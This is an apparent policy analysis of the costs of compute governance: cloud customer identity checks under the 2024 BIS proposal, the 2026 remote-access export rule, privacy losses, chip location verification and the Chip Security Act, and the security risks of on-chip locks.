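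If all 1,837 firms each spent $1 million, the one-off cost would be $1.8 billion. The government's method of spreading costs over ten years makes that about $244 million a year, which is more than its high estimate of the total cost. The true figure would be lower, since many of the firms do not sell cloud services and others could use a supplier's system. The $1 million is one member's estimate, with no published breakdown, but even a tenth of it would be ten times what BIS allowed per firm.

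The coalition also disputed the number of firms. It argued that the government's broad definition fits the census category for hosting and data processing better than the one for telecommunications resellers. The hosting category contains more than 17,000 entities. At the government's high estimate of about $93,000 a firm, they would together pay $1.6 billion a year.

For the number of accounts, the coalition pointed to nearly 200 million live websites and the vast number of people who use virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt internet traffic. These totals are much too large to use as annual figures, because they cover the whole world and include accounts opened years ago. Still, 1.8 million checks looks modest by comparison. If one website in twenty led to a check each year, the ten million checks would cost $390 million at $39 each.

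BIS wanted providers to verify only foreign customers. The coalition replied that a provider cannot know a customer is American until it has checked, and that fear of penalties would lead cautious firms to verify everyone. The proposal gives this argument some support, since it requires providers to work out which customers are American without saying how much evidence is enough. Letting providers accept a customer's own statement would be much cheaper, but it would make the rule easier to evade.

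The reporting duty for AI training raises a similar problem. The coalition says cloud providers cannot see what customers run on their servers and would have to rely on customers to tell them. It asked the government to accept customers' statements as sufficient. If the government agreed, a report might well take the 20 minutes that BIS expected, but monitoring what customers run would be a large new expense, which neither side estimated.

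Some costs would not appear in a compliance budget. The coalition expected customers who disliked the checks, often for privacy reasons, to move to foreign providers. American firms would lose that income, though much of it would be a transfer to foreign firms rather than a loss to the world as a whole. The coalition also feared that firms would move staff from detecting attacks to paperwork, which would weaken the security the checks were supposed to improve.

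### Why scope matters more than price

The table shows how the total cost depends on the price of a check and the number of checks, leaving out set-up and updating costs. The first two rows use the government's low and high figures for the number of checks. The last row assumes that providers check only 500 very large users of compute, a round number chosen for illustration.

| Checks each year | At $39 each | At $500 each | At $4,500 each |
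|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $78,000 | $1 million | $9 million |
| 1.84 million | $71.5 million | $0.9 billion | $8.3 billion |
| 500 | $19,500 | $250,000 | $2.25 million |

Giving the narrow scheme's 500 customers the most expensive bank review would cost $2.25 million, about a thirtieth of the cost of giving the high estimate's 1.84 million customers the government's 20-minute check. Each review costs about 115 times as much as a 20-minute check, but the high estimate has more than 3,600 times as many checks. The two totals would be equal if each review cost $143,000.

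Set-up costs do not change this much. If the 25 core providers each spent $1 million on new systems, and updated their procedures as often as BIS assumed in its high estimate, these two items would add about $4.3 million a year, with the set-up cost spread over ten years. The total would then be roughly $6.6 million a year. Large providers might well spend more than $1 million, but even at ten times that amount the total would be below $40 million a year.

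The narrow design comes from Janet Egan and Lennart Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They proposed that the US government require checks only above a threshold of compute, set to cover the development of the most advanced models and exempt other developers. The threshold would change as the technology did. Providers would keep records on customers above it and report those that seemed high-risk, and they could cut off a customer's access at any time. Providers already measure each customer's usage for billing, so finding the customers above the threshold should cost little.

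The cheap scheme, which checks only 500 very large customers, would give up most of the benefits that a broad one might bring against cybercrime, because someone stealing data or sending fraudulent emails needs only a small rented server. Customers could also evade it more easily by dividing their work among several providers to stay below the threshold. The scheme could be inexpensive protection against a dangerous AI project and still fail the no-regret test, because it would bring almost no benefit if no such project appeared.

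The broad proposal was mostly about cybersecurity, not AI. The 2021 order behind it had already called for identity checks on foreign cloud customers, and the 2023 order added the reports on AI training and the duty to make foreign resellers run checks. The last two lines of the government's table give the costs of those additions, which total $18 million in the high estimate, or about a tenth of the proposal's total. If the cybersecurity rule would have gone ahead anyway, only that tenth counts toward the AI premium. The split is rough, since the AI reports would be of little use without the identity checks.

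### The rule already in force abroad

The 2024 proposal never became binding, but some data centres outside the United States now have to investigate their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the shipper knows that it will supply a large volume of compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The bureau decides on licence applications case by case. The rule also requires licences for chip exports to five more countries, including Brazil.

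A large volume means a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12,000,000. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For the 16-bit operations common in AI training, 12,000,000 TPP equals 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second. That is less than a hundredth of the 10^20 at which the 2023 executive order required companies to report a computing cluster. Chips at the new limit would need about five months, running continuously at full speed, to reach the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations. The limit exempts small customers but applies well below the scale of the largest AI developers.

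An operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several buildings. The law firm Morrison Foerster says that BIS adds up the compute in "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and balance work among themselves as a single system. The firm suggests that operators consider keeping the compute they rent to Chinese-owned companies separate from the rest. This would add to operators' costs, because idle chips on one side could not be used for work on the other.

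Tracing ownership is likely to take up much of the checking. A customer may be registered in Singapore, pay from a Singaporean bank and still have a parent company in Shanghai. The rule requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to look for direct and indirect ownership. This is much closer to a bank's review of a corporate client than to the 20-minute check of 2024, so the coalition's figures are more useful here. At $4,500 a review, an operator with 200 corporate customers would pay $900,000 to examine them all once. It might also have to repeat some of the work, because the licence requirement still applies if the data centre starts supplying such companies after it buys the chips.

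The licence conditions in the January 2026 policy on chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register, include a requirement that the final recipient of the chips run rigorous know-your-customer (KYC) checks to prevent unauthorised remote access.

The remote-access rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. This should spare some ordinary business from the licence requirement. But an operator that relies on the exemption needs to know how its customer uses the chips, and the coalition's members said in 2024 that cloud providers could not see this. The operator may have to ask the customer for a written assurance and decide how far to trust it.

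Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider raising the rule's 12,000,000 limit and its method of adding up linked sites during the public comment period, which runs until 19 January 2027. It also calls some of the government's statements about the legality of earlier rental deals contestable. Operators who relied on the bureau's old advice that its export rules did not cover rented computing power may now need lawyers to defend contracts they thought were legal. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* argues that the new rule narrows the old position without completely overturning it.

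A fair estimate would assign some of this control's cost to preventing an AI catastrophe, though probably the smaller part, because the rule applies to companies according to where they are based, not how dangerous their work is. According to BIS, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed work on the rule. The risks named in the rule include cyber-espionage and better conventional weapons, which are matters of rivalry between states, and the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction.

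Data centres that were already supplying these companies before 19 November face the most urgent expense. To continue, they must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or risk losing access to future chip exports. Even if an operator applies promptly, it cannot control how long BIS takes to decide. If the licence is late, the operator may have to turn away a customer that BIS would eventually have allowed it to serve. It would lose the rent until it found someone else to use the chips, and any time the chips stood idle would be a cost to society as well as to the operator.

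## What identity checks cost in privacy and civil liberties

Estimates of what customer checks would cost cloud companies leave out the privacy that customers would give up. The American proposal of January 2024 was a response to foreign hackers, but it could have led cloud companies to identify many people who had done nothing wrong, including Americans.

### How a rule about foreigners reaches Americans

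Cloud providers would have to verify only foreign customers' details, but to know who is foreign, they have to check domestic customers too. A hacker in another country can give an address in Ohio and use a VPN to appear to connect from there. The provider can't tell him from a woman who really lives in Ohio without checking both.

The President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), a panel made up largely of technology and telecommunications executives, asked officials and companies whether there was another way to tell foreign users from domestic ones. NSTAC's *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023) reports that nobody had an easy or consistent answer, and concludes that companies cannot make the distinction quickly and accurately.

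The proposal would exempt an account from the other duties only after the provider had verified that the customer and any owners were American, which adds to the pressure to check Americans. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition also points to fines of up to $250,000 per violation, whereas a provider that checks an American needlessly risks only losing a customer.

Some providers might still have used lighter checks, because each could have set its own procedures according to risk. A small web host could perhaps have accepted an American bank card as sufficient evidence that a customer was American. But the Bureau of Industry and Security was apparently unsure whether the details it planned to collect would be enough to tell foreigners from Americans, since it asked the public for comment on this.

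It is also unclear how many services the rule would cover. The coalition feared that the definition might be read to include VPNs, blogging platforms and online folders for family photos. It thought this reading was wrong but expected cautious companies to follow it anyway.

### What the records would contain

The provider would record the names, contact details and payment details of customers and company owners. It would also log the IP addresses foreign customers used to access their accounts, with dates and times. An IP address usually gives a rough location, so several years of these logs could show where someone lived, when they worked and when they travelled.

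BIS wanted providers to keep the records for two years after an account closed, so that law enforcement would have time to obtain them if the account came under suspicion. Only employees who needed the records would have been allowed to see them, although providers could share information about threats with other companies and the government where the law allowed. BIS asked for comments on making providers delete the details of customers who turned out to be American, but did not propose requiring it.

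Most of this information would stay with the provider until investigators requested it with a subpoena or other legal order. Reports on foreign customers training large AI models would go to the Commerce Department without any such request.

### Leaks, lost users and new uses

A company that holds more identity records has more for thieves to take. In 2025, criminals bribed customer-support contractors at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange required by law to identify its customers, and obtained personal details that included images of identity documents. People can't change a stolen date of birth the way they can change a password, and they seldom change their address. Coin Center, an advocacy group for cryptocurrency users, warns that criminals can reuse stolen details for many years.

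Part of this danger exists already. BIS believed that many providers were already collecting the information, and they need some of it to take payment. The added danger comes from records a provider would not otherwise have kept, such as evidence of identity and details of a company's owners. Careful design could reduce the added danger. For example, the proposal would require a description of the customer's evidence rather than a copy, so a provider could inspect a passport and then delete the image. But a provider worried about proving its compliance might well keep the image.

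Some people would avoid the service altogether. A journalist in an authoritarian country might rent an American server to publish articles or receive documents from sources. One person who briefed NSTAC warned that people living under such governments might be reluctant to hand over their details, for fear that their own security services would obtain them. American providers would have to verify these customers because they are foreign.

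Nobody has measured how many people identity checks would deter. Another person told NSTAC that when a different government introduced such checks, customers did not want to provide more information and business there was significantly affected, but the committee gives no figures. Most cloud customers already reveal who they are when they pay by card. Those who try to stay anonymous are probably a small minority that includes both criminals and dissidents. But a dissident who is identified may go to prison, and the alternative to an American provider may be less secure.

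Governments can also find new uses for identity records. The 2024 proposal already went beyond investigating individuals by letting the Commerce Secretary restrict or ban accounts for people in any country where a significant number of people used American cloud services for cyberattacks. An innocent customer could lose access because of what other people in her country had done.

Some advocates of compute governance want records of what people do with their accounts as well as who they are. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that cloud providers log all access and usage under each user's verified identity, and that regulators inspect the logs. This logging would be easier to introduce once providers had built the identity checks.

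### The advisory committee's objection

In September 2023, four months before BIS published its proposal, NSTAC advised the President that identity checks on foreign cloud customers were unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign hackers. Experts told the committee that the most dangerous groups, such as those working for governments, were also the best at evading checks. These groups could use American addresses and phone numbers or break into someone else's account, and a rule aimed at foreigners would give them even more reason to pose as Americans.

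Some of the experts who briefed the committee also thought the checks would enlarge the market for stolen identities. Once an account required a real person's details, criminals would pay more for details that pass the check, and thieves would have more reason to steal them, including from the cloud companies' own records. The committee did not include this view in its numbered findings.

There is some evidence of such a market. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* describes a robust criminal trade in stolen cloud logins, often for accounts that their owners have stopped using. An identity check when the account opens does not stop this, and may point investigators towards the innocent owner. The Digital Citizens Alliance (2025), a campaign group, found more than 7,000 fraud entries targeting ID.me, a company that verifies identities for 20 federal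 and 45 state agencies. These entries show that criminals want to defeat identity checks, but not how often they succeed or how much of the trade the checks created.

The committee had an interest in the outcome, since Amazon's chief security officer and Broadcom's chief executive led the study and the working group included people from Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The Record's *Tech industry leaders and White House clash over plan* reports that NSTAC approved the recommendations unanimously. A senior Biden administration official replied that responsible companies in most industries know who their customers are, especially customers who could abuse their services. Mark Montgomery, who had directed a congressional commission on cybersecurity, said the report made him wonder whether anyone in the industry wanted higher standards.

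The committee's evidence was also thin. It acknowledged that nobody had properly documented the scale of the abuse, and that it had seen no rigorous studies comparing ways to separate foreign abusers from domestic ones. Without that evidence, it is as hard to show that checks would fail as that they would work. The finding also concerned the terms of the 2021 executive order, which included collecting national identification information. BIS left national identification numbers out of the requirements it proposed, which resolved part of the privacy objection but not the point about evasion.

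Michael Daniel, a former cybersecurity official in the Obama administration, asked whether another method could catch fraudulent accounts while storing less information about people. NSTAC preferred to have more providers adopt the fraud-detection practices that some already use. These practices also reduce privacy. For example, NSTAC suggested stopping resellers from accepting problematic forms of payment such as cryptocurrency, which some honest customers use to stay anonymous.

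### What the Constitution protects

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant to search a home. Records held by a company have weaker protection. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court decided that a bank customer had no constitutional right to keep investigators from his cheques and deposit slips, because he had shared them with his bank. The Court thought it made no difference that the law had forced the bank to keep copies, as Miller objected. A cloud company's record of a customer's name and address looks very similar to those bank records.

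In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a long history of a phone's movements from the phone company, even though the company owns the records. A cloud customer could argue that years of IP addresses and login times reveal her life in much the same way. Her argument would be weaker, because people carry a phone everywhere but log in to a cloud account only occasionally. *Legal Concerns and Challenges in Cloud Computing* (2019) expresses doubt that courts will extend Fourth Amendment protection to cloud users.

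The First Amendment, which protects free speech and association, partly protects anonymity. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a Californian rule requiring charities to disclose their major donors to the state. California had collected the names from tens of thousands of charities and rarely used them in investigations. A blogger who had to identify herself to a web host could make a similar complaint. A company renting thousands of chips would probably have a harder time, since *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI hardware is outside the First Amendment, while the status of software is unsettled. Foreigners abroad, whom the proposal targeted, generally cannot rely on either amendment.

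It is also unclear how much help the government can demand from a company. The best-known dispute began when the FBI wanted Apple to help it get into a suspected terrorist's iPhone. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) recount in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* that the FBI paid someone else to break into the phone before the court hearing, so the question went unanswered. They expect similar resistance if a government requires chips to report on how companies use them.

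*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) explains that existing law on online communications lets American companies disclose information to the authorities in an emergency, under conditions the companies set, but requires them to report child sexual abuse material. Under the proposal, they would also have to report AI training, although training a large model is usually lawful. The coalition also doubts that the emergency-powers law behind the proposal lets the Commerce Department regulate dealings that involve only Americans.

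### Fifty years of bank reports

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 gives some idea of how a system like this develops. It requires American banks and many other businesses to report cash transactions above $10,000 and, under later rules, suspicious activity. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury.

According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), businesses filed 21.5 million cash reports that year and 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. Officials searched the data more than 63.9 million times, and 464 federal, state and local agencies had access to FinCEN's search tool.

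Investigators use the data, but it is hard to say how much of it they need. According to FinCEN, 88.6% of the cases that criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) opened in 2025 involved a main subject who appeared in at least one bank report. Only 11.7% of the agency's investigations began with a report. So in most cases, the investigators already had a reason to look at someone before they found the reports.

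Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees this as an argument for warrants. If bank data is mostly useful once police suspect somebody, they could ask a judge for it then. *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (Anthony 2026) estimates that suspicious-activity reports started only about 275 IRS investigations in 2025. That figure is a poor measure of the whole system because it leaves out every other agency, and the paper compares it with a total made up mostly of routine cash reports. The FBI alone arrested 5,957 people with some link to the reports, though FinCEN does not say how many the FBI would have caught anyway.

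The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that about 5.4% of the cash reports filed between 2014 and 2023 had been looked at, according to regreport.info's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024). The true share is probably higher, because this figure covers only searches through FinCEN's own portal. In 2025, federal agencies with a direct connection to the data made about 96% of all searches. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law enforcement agencies usually do not track how useful suspicious-activity reports are, so no comparable official figure exists for them.

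Innocent customers can also lose their accounts. A bank that keeps a suspicious customer may face a large fine if he turns out to be a criminal, but a bank that closes an honest customer's account usually loses only that customer's business. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in 2025. Neither FinCEN's review nor Anthony, who raises the problem, gives the number of customers who lost accounts.

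Cloud providers would face similar incentives. The proposal called for procedures to help legitimate customers who failed a check, but providers would also have to decide when to close accounts they could not verify. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the 1.84 million checks in the government's high estimate wrongly failed honest customers. Then 18,400 customers a year could lose their accounts or be unable to open one. Losing an account could be very serious for a small business that runs its website and stores its files with one provider.

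Comparing the 2024 proposal to bank reporting exaggerates its surveillance in one respect. Banks send millions of reports to a central database that officials can search without a warrant. Cloud companies would keep most of their records themselves until somebody asked for them, which is closer to what Anthony recommends. But BIS also asked for comments on whether providers should send the government "red flags", meaning signs of possible cyberattacks. These would be much more like the suspicious-activity reports that banks file. NSTAC thought such a system needed more study, partly because nobody had explained what would count as suspicious.

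### Checking only the largest customers

Most of these objections are weak if providers check only customers who buy very large amounts of compute. A person who rents thousands of advanced chips is almost always acting for a company. Bloggers, dissidents and people storing family photos would never come near the threshold.

The checks would not have to reveal what customers were doing. Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* points out that a provider can tell whether an order meets the threshold from its size alone. Some providers sell "confidential" computing, which makes it technically impossible for them to see a customer's data.

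Some private individuals would still have to identify themselves. No more than four people can each own at least a quarter of a company, and a few others may control it. If each company had to identify five people, a scheme with 500 customers would collect details on 2,500 people. The companies would also reveal something about their plans, since a very large order for compute may mean that a company is developing a new model. These are real costs, but they fall on people and businesses with lawyers to defend their interests.

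The narrow scheme might come to cover ever smaller customers unless the government keeps raising its threshold. The $10,000 limit for cash reports, for example, has not changed since 1972. GAO calculated that if the limit had kept up with inflation, it would have been $72,880 in 2023, and at least 90% of the reports filed each year since 2014 would not have been required. Inflation took half a century to make that limit about seven times stricter. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, a threshold set as a number of operations would become seven times cheaper to reach in less than six years.

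### Putting a price on privacy

Data breaches are the easiest of these harms to price. Suppose a provider opens a million accounts a year, the average customer stays for three years, and the provider keeps each customer's record for two years after they leave. It then holds about five million records at any time. If thieves have a 1% chance of stealing them all in a given year, and the theft costs each victim $200 in money and time, the expected loss is $10 million a year. These numbers are invented, but researchers could estimate each from past breaches.

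The loss of privacy is harder to value when nothing leaks. One method is to ask how much customers would want to be paid for their details. If the answer were $50, the 1.84 million checks in the government's high estimate would cost $92 million a year in lost privacy, raising that estimate's total of $171.7 million by more than half. At the same price, the loss of privacy under the narrow scheme would cost $125,000 for its 2,500 people.

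The average value people place on their privacy doesn't show how much some of them have to lose. Many customers would give up their details for a small discount, while a dissident might refuse at any price. The risk of later misuse is also hard to include, because it depends on who governs in the future and what they do with the records. Some people would reject the whole calculation because they believe a government may not take away a right to privacy just because the benefits are greater. They would want limits on the design, such as warrants and early deletion, whatever the calculation showed.

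A cost estimate that leaves out privacy treats the loss of privacy as zero. This makes a broad scheme look better than it should compared with a narrow one, and makes a scheme that stores passport scans look no worse than one that deletes them. When a dollar figure would be little more than a guess, the estimate could instead list how many people are identified, how long their records are kept, how many agencies can search them, and how many honest customers lose their accounts.

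## What chipmakers pay to track, vet and lock their products

Companies that make and sell AI chips also have to check their customers, and Congress may soon require them to track chips after delivery. Some proposals would also build locks into the chips to limit their use. Vetting and tracking look cheap compared with the hardware, but a lock that slowed every chip slightly, or scared buyers away, could cost billions of dollars a year.

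### Vetting buyers and designers

An exporter of advanced chips has to establish where they are going, who will use them and whether the sale needs a licence. The remote-access rule of November 2026 made this harder by requiring a licence for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil unless the buyer qualifies as American-owned. The exporter must report the exempt sales too. According to Morrison Foerster, the controls on remote access also apply to foreign products that contain an American chip, however small its share of their value. A company that builds servers abroad therefore has to ask the same questions about its customers as the chipmaker does.

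Waiting for a licence can cost more than applying for one. If a lawyer spends 40 hours on an application, at the $157 an hour that BIS assumed for its cloud proposal, the paperwork costs about $6,300. If 1,000 chips worth $30,000 each sit in a warehouse for two months, the money tied up in them costs $350,000 at 7% a year. A maker with other customers waiting can avoid most of that loss by serving them first, but the buyer whose order needs the licence still has to wait.

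Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia, said that honest customers who had passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance" (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). He called it time-consuming and did not yet know whether it would slow his sales.

Foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, have a different problem, because a front company could order a restricted AI chip and describe it as something else. American rules therefore presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips if the designer lacks approved or authorised status. The foundry, or the company that packages and tests the chips, has to overcome that presumption before it can treat them as unrestricted. Morrison Foerster says the November rule left fewer ways to do so, depending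 on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based.

A presumption like this shifts the burden of proof from the government to industry. If one order in a thousand is for a disguised AI chip, the designers and foundries behind the other 999 still have to document what they are making. Some of those designers will be small firms whose products have nothing to do with AI.

### Nvidia's compliance programme

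On 17 November 2026, Nvidia set up a board committee on national security and export controls. The committee has three directors, meets at least quarterly and will hire outside experts in law, national security and trade. Nvidia's existing national security and trade compliance teams now report to the committee. Two weeks later, Nvidia created the post of chief compliance officer and a new national security team under a vice president. It also said it would keep visiting customers' sites to confirm that its chips were still there.

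Nvidia did not publish a budget for any of this, but a compliance staff of 500 would cost roughly $123 million a year at the $118 an hour that BIS assumed for a manager. Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter was $115.8 billion, according to *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. If revenue continued at that rate for a year, the staff would cost less than 0.03% of it.

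Nvidia may lose more from caution than it spends on salaries. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the newspaper that the committee might lead the company to restrict itself and gradually lose its competitive edge. A Chinese state outlet has an interest in that conclusion, but the mechanism is plausible. Compliance officers may refuse sales that the rules allow, because they are blamed for bad sales and get little credit for good ones.

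Little of this spending should count as a cost of AI safety. Nvidia expanded its programme while American officials were investigating how its chips reached China, and it would probably have done so even if nobody had worried about an AI catastrophe.

### How a chip's reply shows where it is

A chip's reply to a trusted server cannot travel faster than light, so the delay puts a limit on how far away the chip is. If t is the time for the round trip and c is the speed of light, the distance, d, satisfies:

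d ≤ c × t / 2

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip delay allows at most 150 kilometres between a chip and a server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 17 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore. A chip that replies in two milliseconds is within 300 kilometres of the server. Replies to several servers narrow the area further, because the chip must be within range of all of them.

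A slow reply proves much less. Signals travel through optical fibre at about two thirds of the speed of light, cables take detours, and busy networks add delay, so a chip looks farther away than it is. An error of a fifth of a millisecond adds 30 kilometres to the estimated distance. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China but not to tell neighbouring data centres apart, and it doesn't show who is renting the chip.

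The server must also verify that the right chip is answering. Each chip therefore needs a secret key and firmware (built-in control software) that uses the key to sign a reply, a process called attestation. Nvidia supports attestation only on its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so exporters would have to check older chips another way, such as by visiting. Voltgrid News reports that a well-resourced adversary might still make a chip appear to be in a permitted place. One way would be to extract the chip's key and answer from a machine there.

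Nvidia already has a working tool, Fleet Intelligence, which covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. It uses data from the servers and the speed of their replies, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (younger cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States. Martin reports that the tool is free and also monitors the health of a customer's GPUs. That gives some owners a reason to install it voluntarily, but if it were reason enough for everyone, the tool would have spread without a requirement.

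Since much of the software exists, most of the running cost would probably come from following up chips that fail the check. The following example uses invented numbers for a million chips abroad:

| Yearly cost | If 1% of chips fail | If 10% fail |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trusted servers at $10,000 each | $1 million | $1 million |
| Two hours of a manager's time per failure | $2.4 million | $23.6 million |
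| A $5,000 site visit for one failure in ten | $5 million | $50 million |
| Total | $8.4 million | $74.6 million |
| Cost per chip | $8 | $75 |

Even the higher figure is only 0.25% of the price of a $30,000 chip, though the owner would pay it every year. Visits could cost less, because chips in the same building tend to lose their connection at the same time and one inspector can check them all.

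### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require this kind of tracking. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed an amended version in March 2026. Under that version, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export or move abroad, within a year of enactment. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks for illegal diversion "to the maximum extent practicable".

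The definition covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, as well as periodic audits of the buyer's site. The department would choose among them, so the Act could cost little more than the inspections Nvidia already carries out, or it could require every exported chip to respond to a server.

Exporters would also have to tell BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was still where it should be, once they had had a reasonable time to investigate or repair the fault. In the example above, a 1% failure rate means 10,000 cases a year, and exporters would have to report any that staff could not resolve in time. The department would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them. It could also keep a record of the location and user of every exported chip.

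Rehman, who supports the Act and has no legal training, objects that it is too slow and that "periodic" audits could let operators move incriminating equipment off site before auditors arrive. Surprise inspections would be more effective but would cost more, since an operator would need staff ready to receive inspectors at any time.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course they could track the chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports his account and notes that nobody put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for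 comment. Foster wants the bill to pass, which may bias his account, but two weeks later Nvidia decided to require Fleet Intelligence, which supports it. The industry's objection remains reasonable for older chips and for the stronger mechanisms that the department might demand later.

By early December 2026 the Act was close to becoming law. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed, and that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The final text may differ from the committee's version.

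If the Act passes, it will add less than the full cost of tracking, because Nvidia has already started. But Nvidia announced its requirement while Congress was deciding whether to impose one, and the prospect of the Act may well have been part of the reason.

### Locks and the risk of a back door

Building a mechanism that limits what a chip can do takes much more engineering than building one that reports where the chip is. Development alone could take years. Engineers would have to make the lock hard to remove without making the chip unreliable, and they cannot replace a faulty circuit in a chip they have already sold.

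The cost of a lock depends far more on its design than on compliance paperwork, because even a small loss of speed would be expensive. If a lock made a $30,000 chip 1% slower and buyers valued it 1% less, the loss would be $300 a chip, several times the higher estimate for location checks. Tao and Chi give Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the quarter as $107.6 billion. A 1% loss of value on a year of sales at that rate would be about $4.3 billion. A separate small processor could do the metering without interrupting the main one, and the loss of speed might then be close to zero.

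The main security objection comes from Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which considers chips that would examine the computations running on them for malicious uses of AI. Ball grants that these chips could monitor how people use models that anyone can download, which the models' developers cannot do. But he argues that such a mechanism would be at least a security vulnerability that the government had forced into all advanced AI hardware, and at worst a back door through which the government could watch all the computing done on those chips.

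Ball's evidence comes from telecommunications. American law requires phone networks to give police a way to tap calls, and Chinese hackers who broke into those networks used it, at least in part. A mandatory entrance attracts attackers because it exists everywhere and owners aren't allowed to close it. He also expects inspection to push some AI work onto ordinary consumer hardware and into an underground market.

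Supporters of on-chip mechanisms can answer that most designs do not need access to customers' data. A location check reveals where a chip is, and an operation counter reveals how much computing it has done. Owners also already depend on the maker to protect a powerful key, because modern chips accept firmware updates signed with it. Publishing the design would let outsiders look for hidden functions.

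This answer is good for location checks but weaker for locks, because a thief with the key to a remote lock can switch chips off, while one with the key to a location check can lie about where they are. If an attacker disabled a million chips that rent for $2 an hour, and repairs took three days, the lost rent would be $144 million, not counting the harm to hospitals, banks and other users. Ball's objection applies almost fully to chips that inspect their own workloads, since their purpose is to read the customer's work. The danger would remain even if AI never caused a catastrophe, because spies and criminals would still want the key.

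### Costs that begin with the proposal

As soon as a government proposes a tracking or locking feature, companies pay lawyers to read the bill and lobbyists to change it. Slower chips, stolen keys and failed location checks cost money only if somebody builds the feature. At the December hearing, Senator Jim Banks told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million fighting an earlier chip bill of his. Faisal reports that Huang did not address the figure.

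Suspicion may cost chipmakers much more. A foreign buyer cannot inspect billions of transistors to confirm that a chip has no hidden switch. Once Washington has discussed requiring one, buyers have less reason to believe a chipmaker's denial, even if it is true. The Act's provision for stronger mechanisms could prolong that doubt for four years while the Commerce Department decides what to require.

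*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that Beijing protested in July, when Congress moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other measures to the defence bill. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecommunications analyst, told the Global Times that China should keep developing its own chips and that many everyday AI tasks do not need the most advanced ones. Ball likewise argues that on-chip mechanisms would give rival countries another reason to build their own computing industry, though he thinks they will build one anyway. If he is right about that, only the speed-up should count against the mechanisms.

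In China the extra loss is probably small, since export controls have already removed most of Nvidia's market there. More sales could be lost in other countries, but some buyers there may prefer a chip that Washington can track to no chip at all. Rudometkin told Martin that his company would gladly promise to install Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers in Malaysia get approval. A location check could therefore win sales as well as lose them. A remote lock is less attractive to buyers, because someone in Washington could turn the chips off even after the sale was approved.

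## Chip sales lost to export controls

Lost chip sales are the largest cost that critics of compute governance can cite. The US government estimated that the cloud customer checks it proposed in 2024 would cost up to $171.7 million a year, while Nvidia expected one change to the export rules in 2025 to cost it $8 billion in sales in three months. The company accounts behind such sales figures are reliable, but a lost sale is not the same as a cost to society, and the United States adopted most of the controls because of its rivalry with China.

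### The write-offs of 2025

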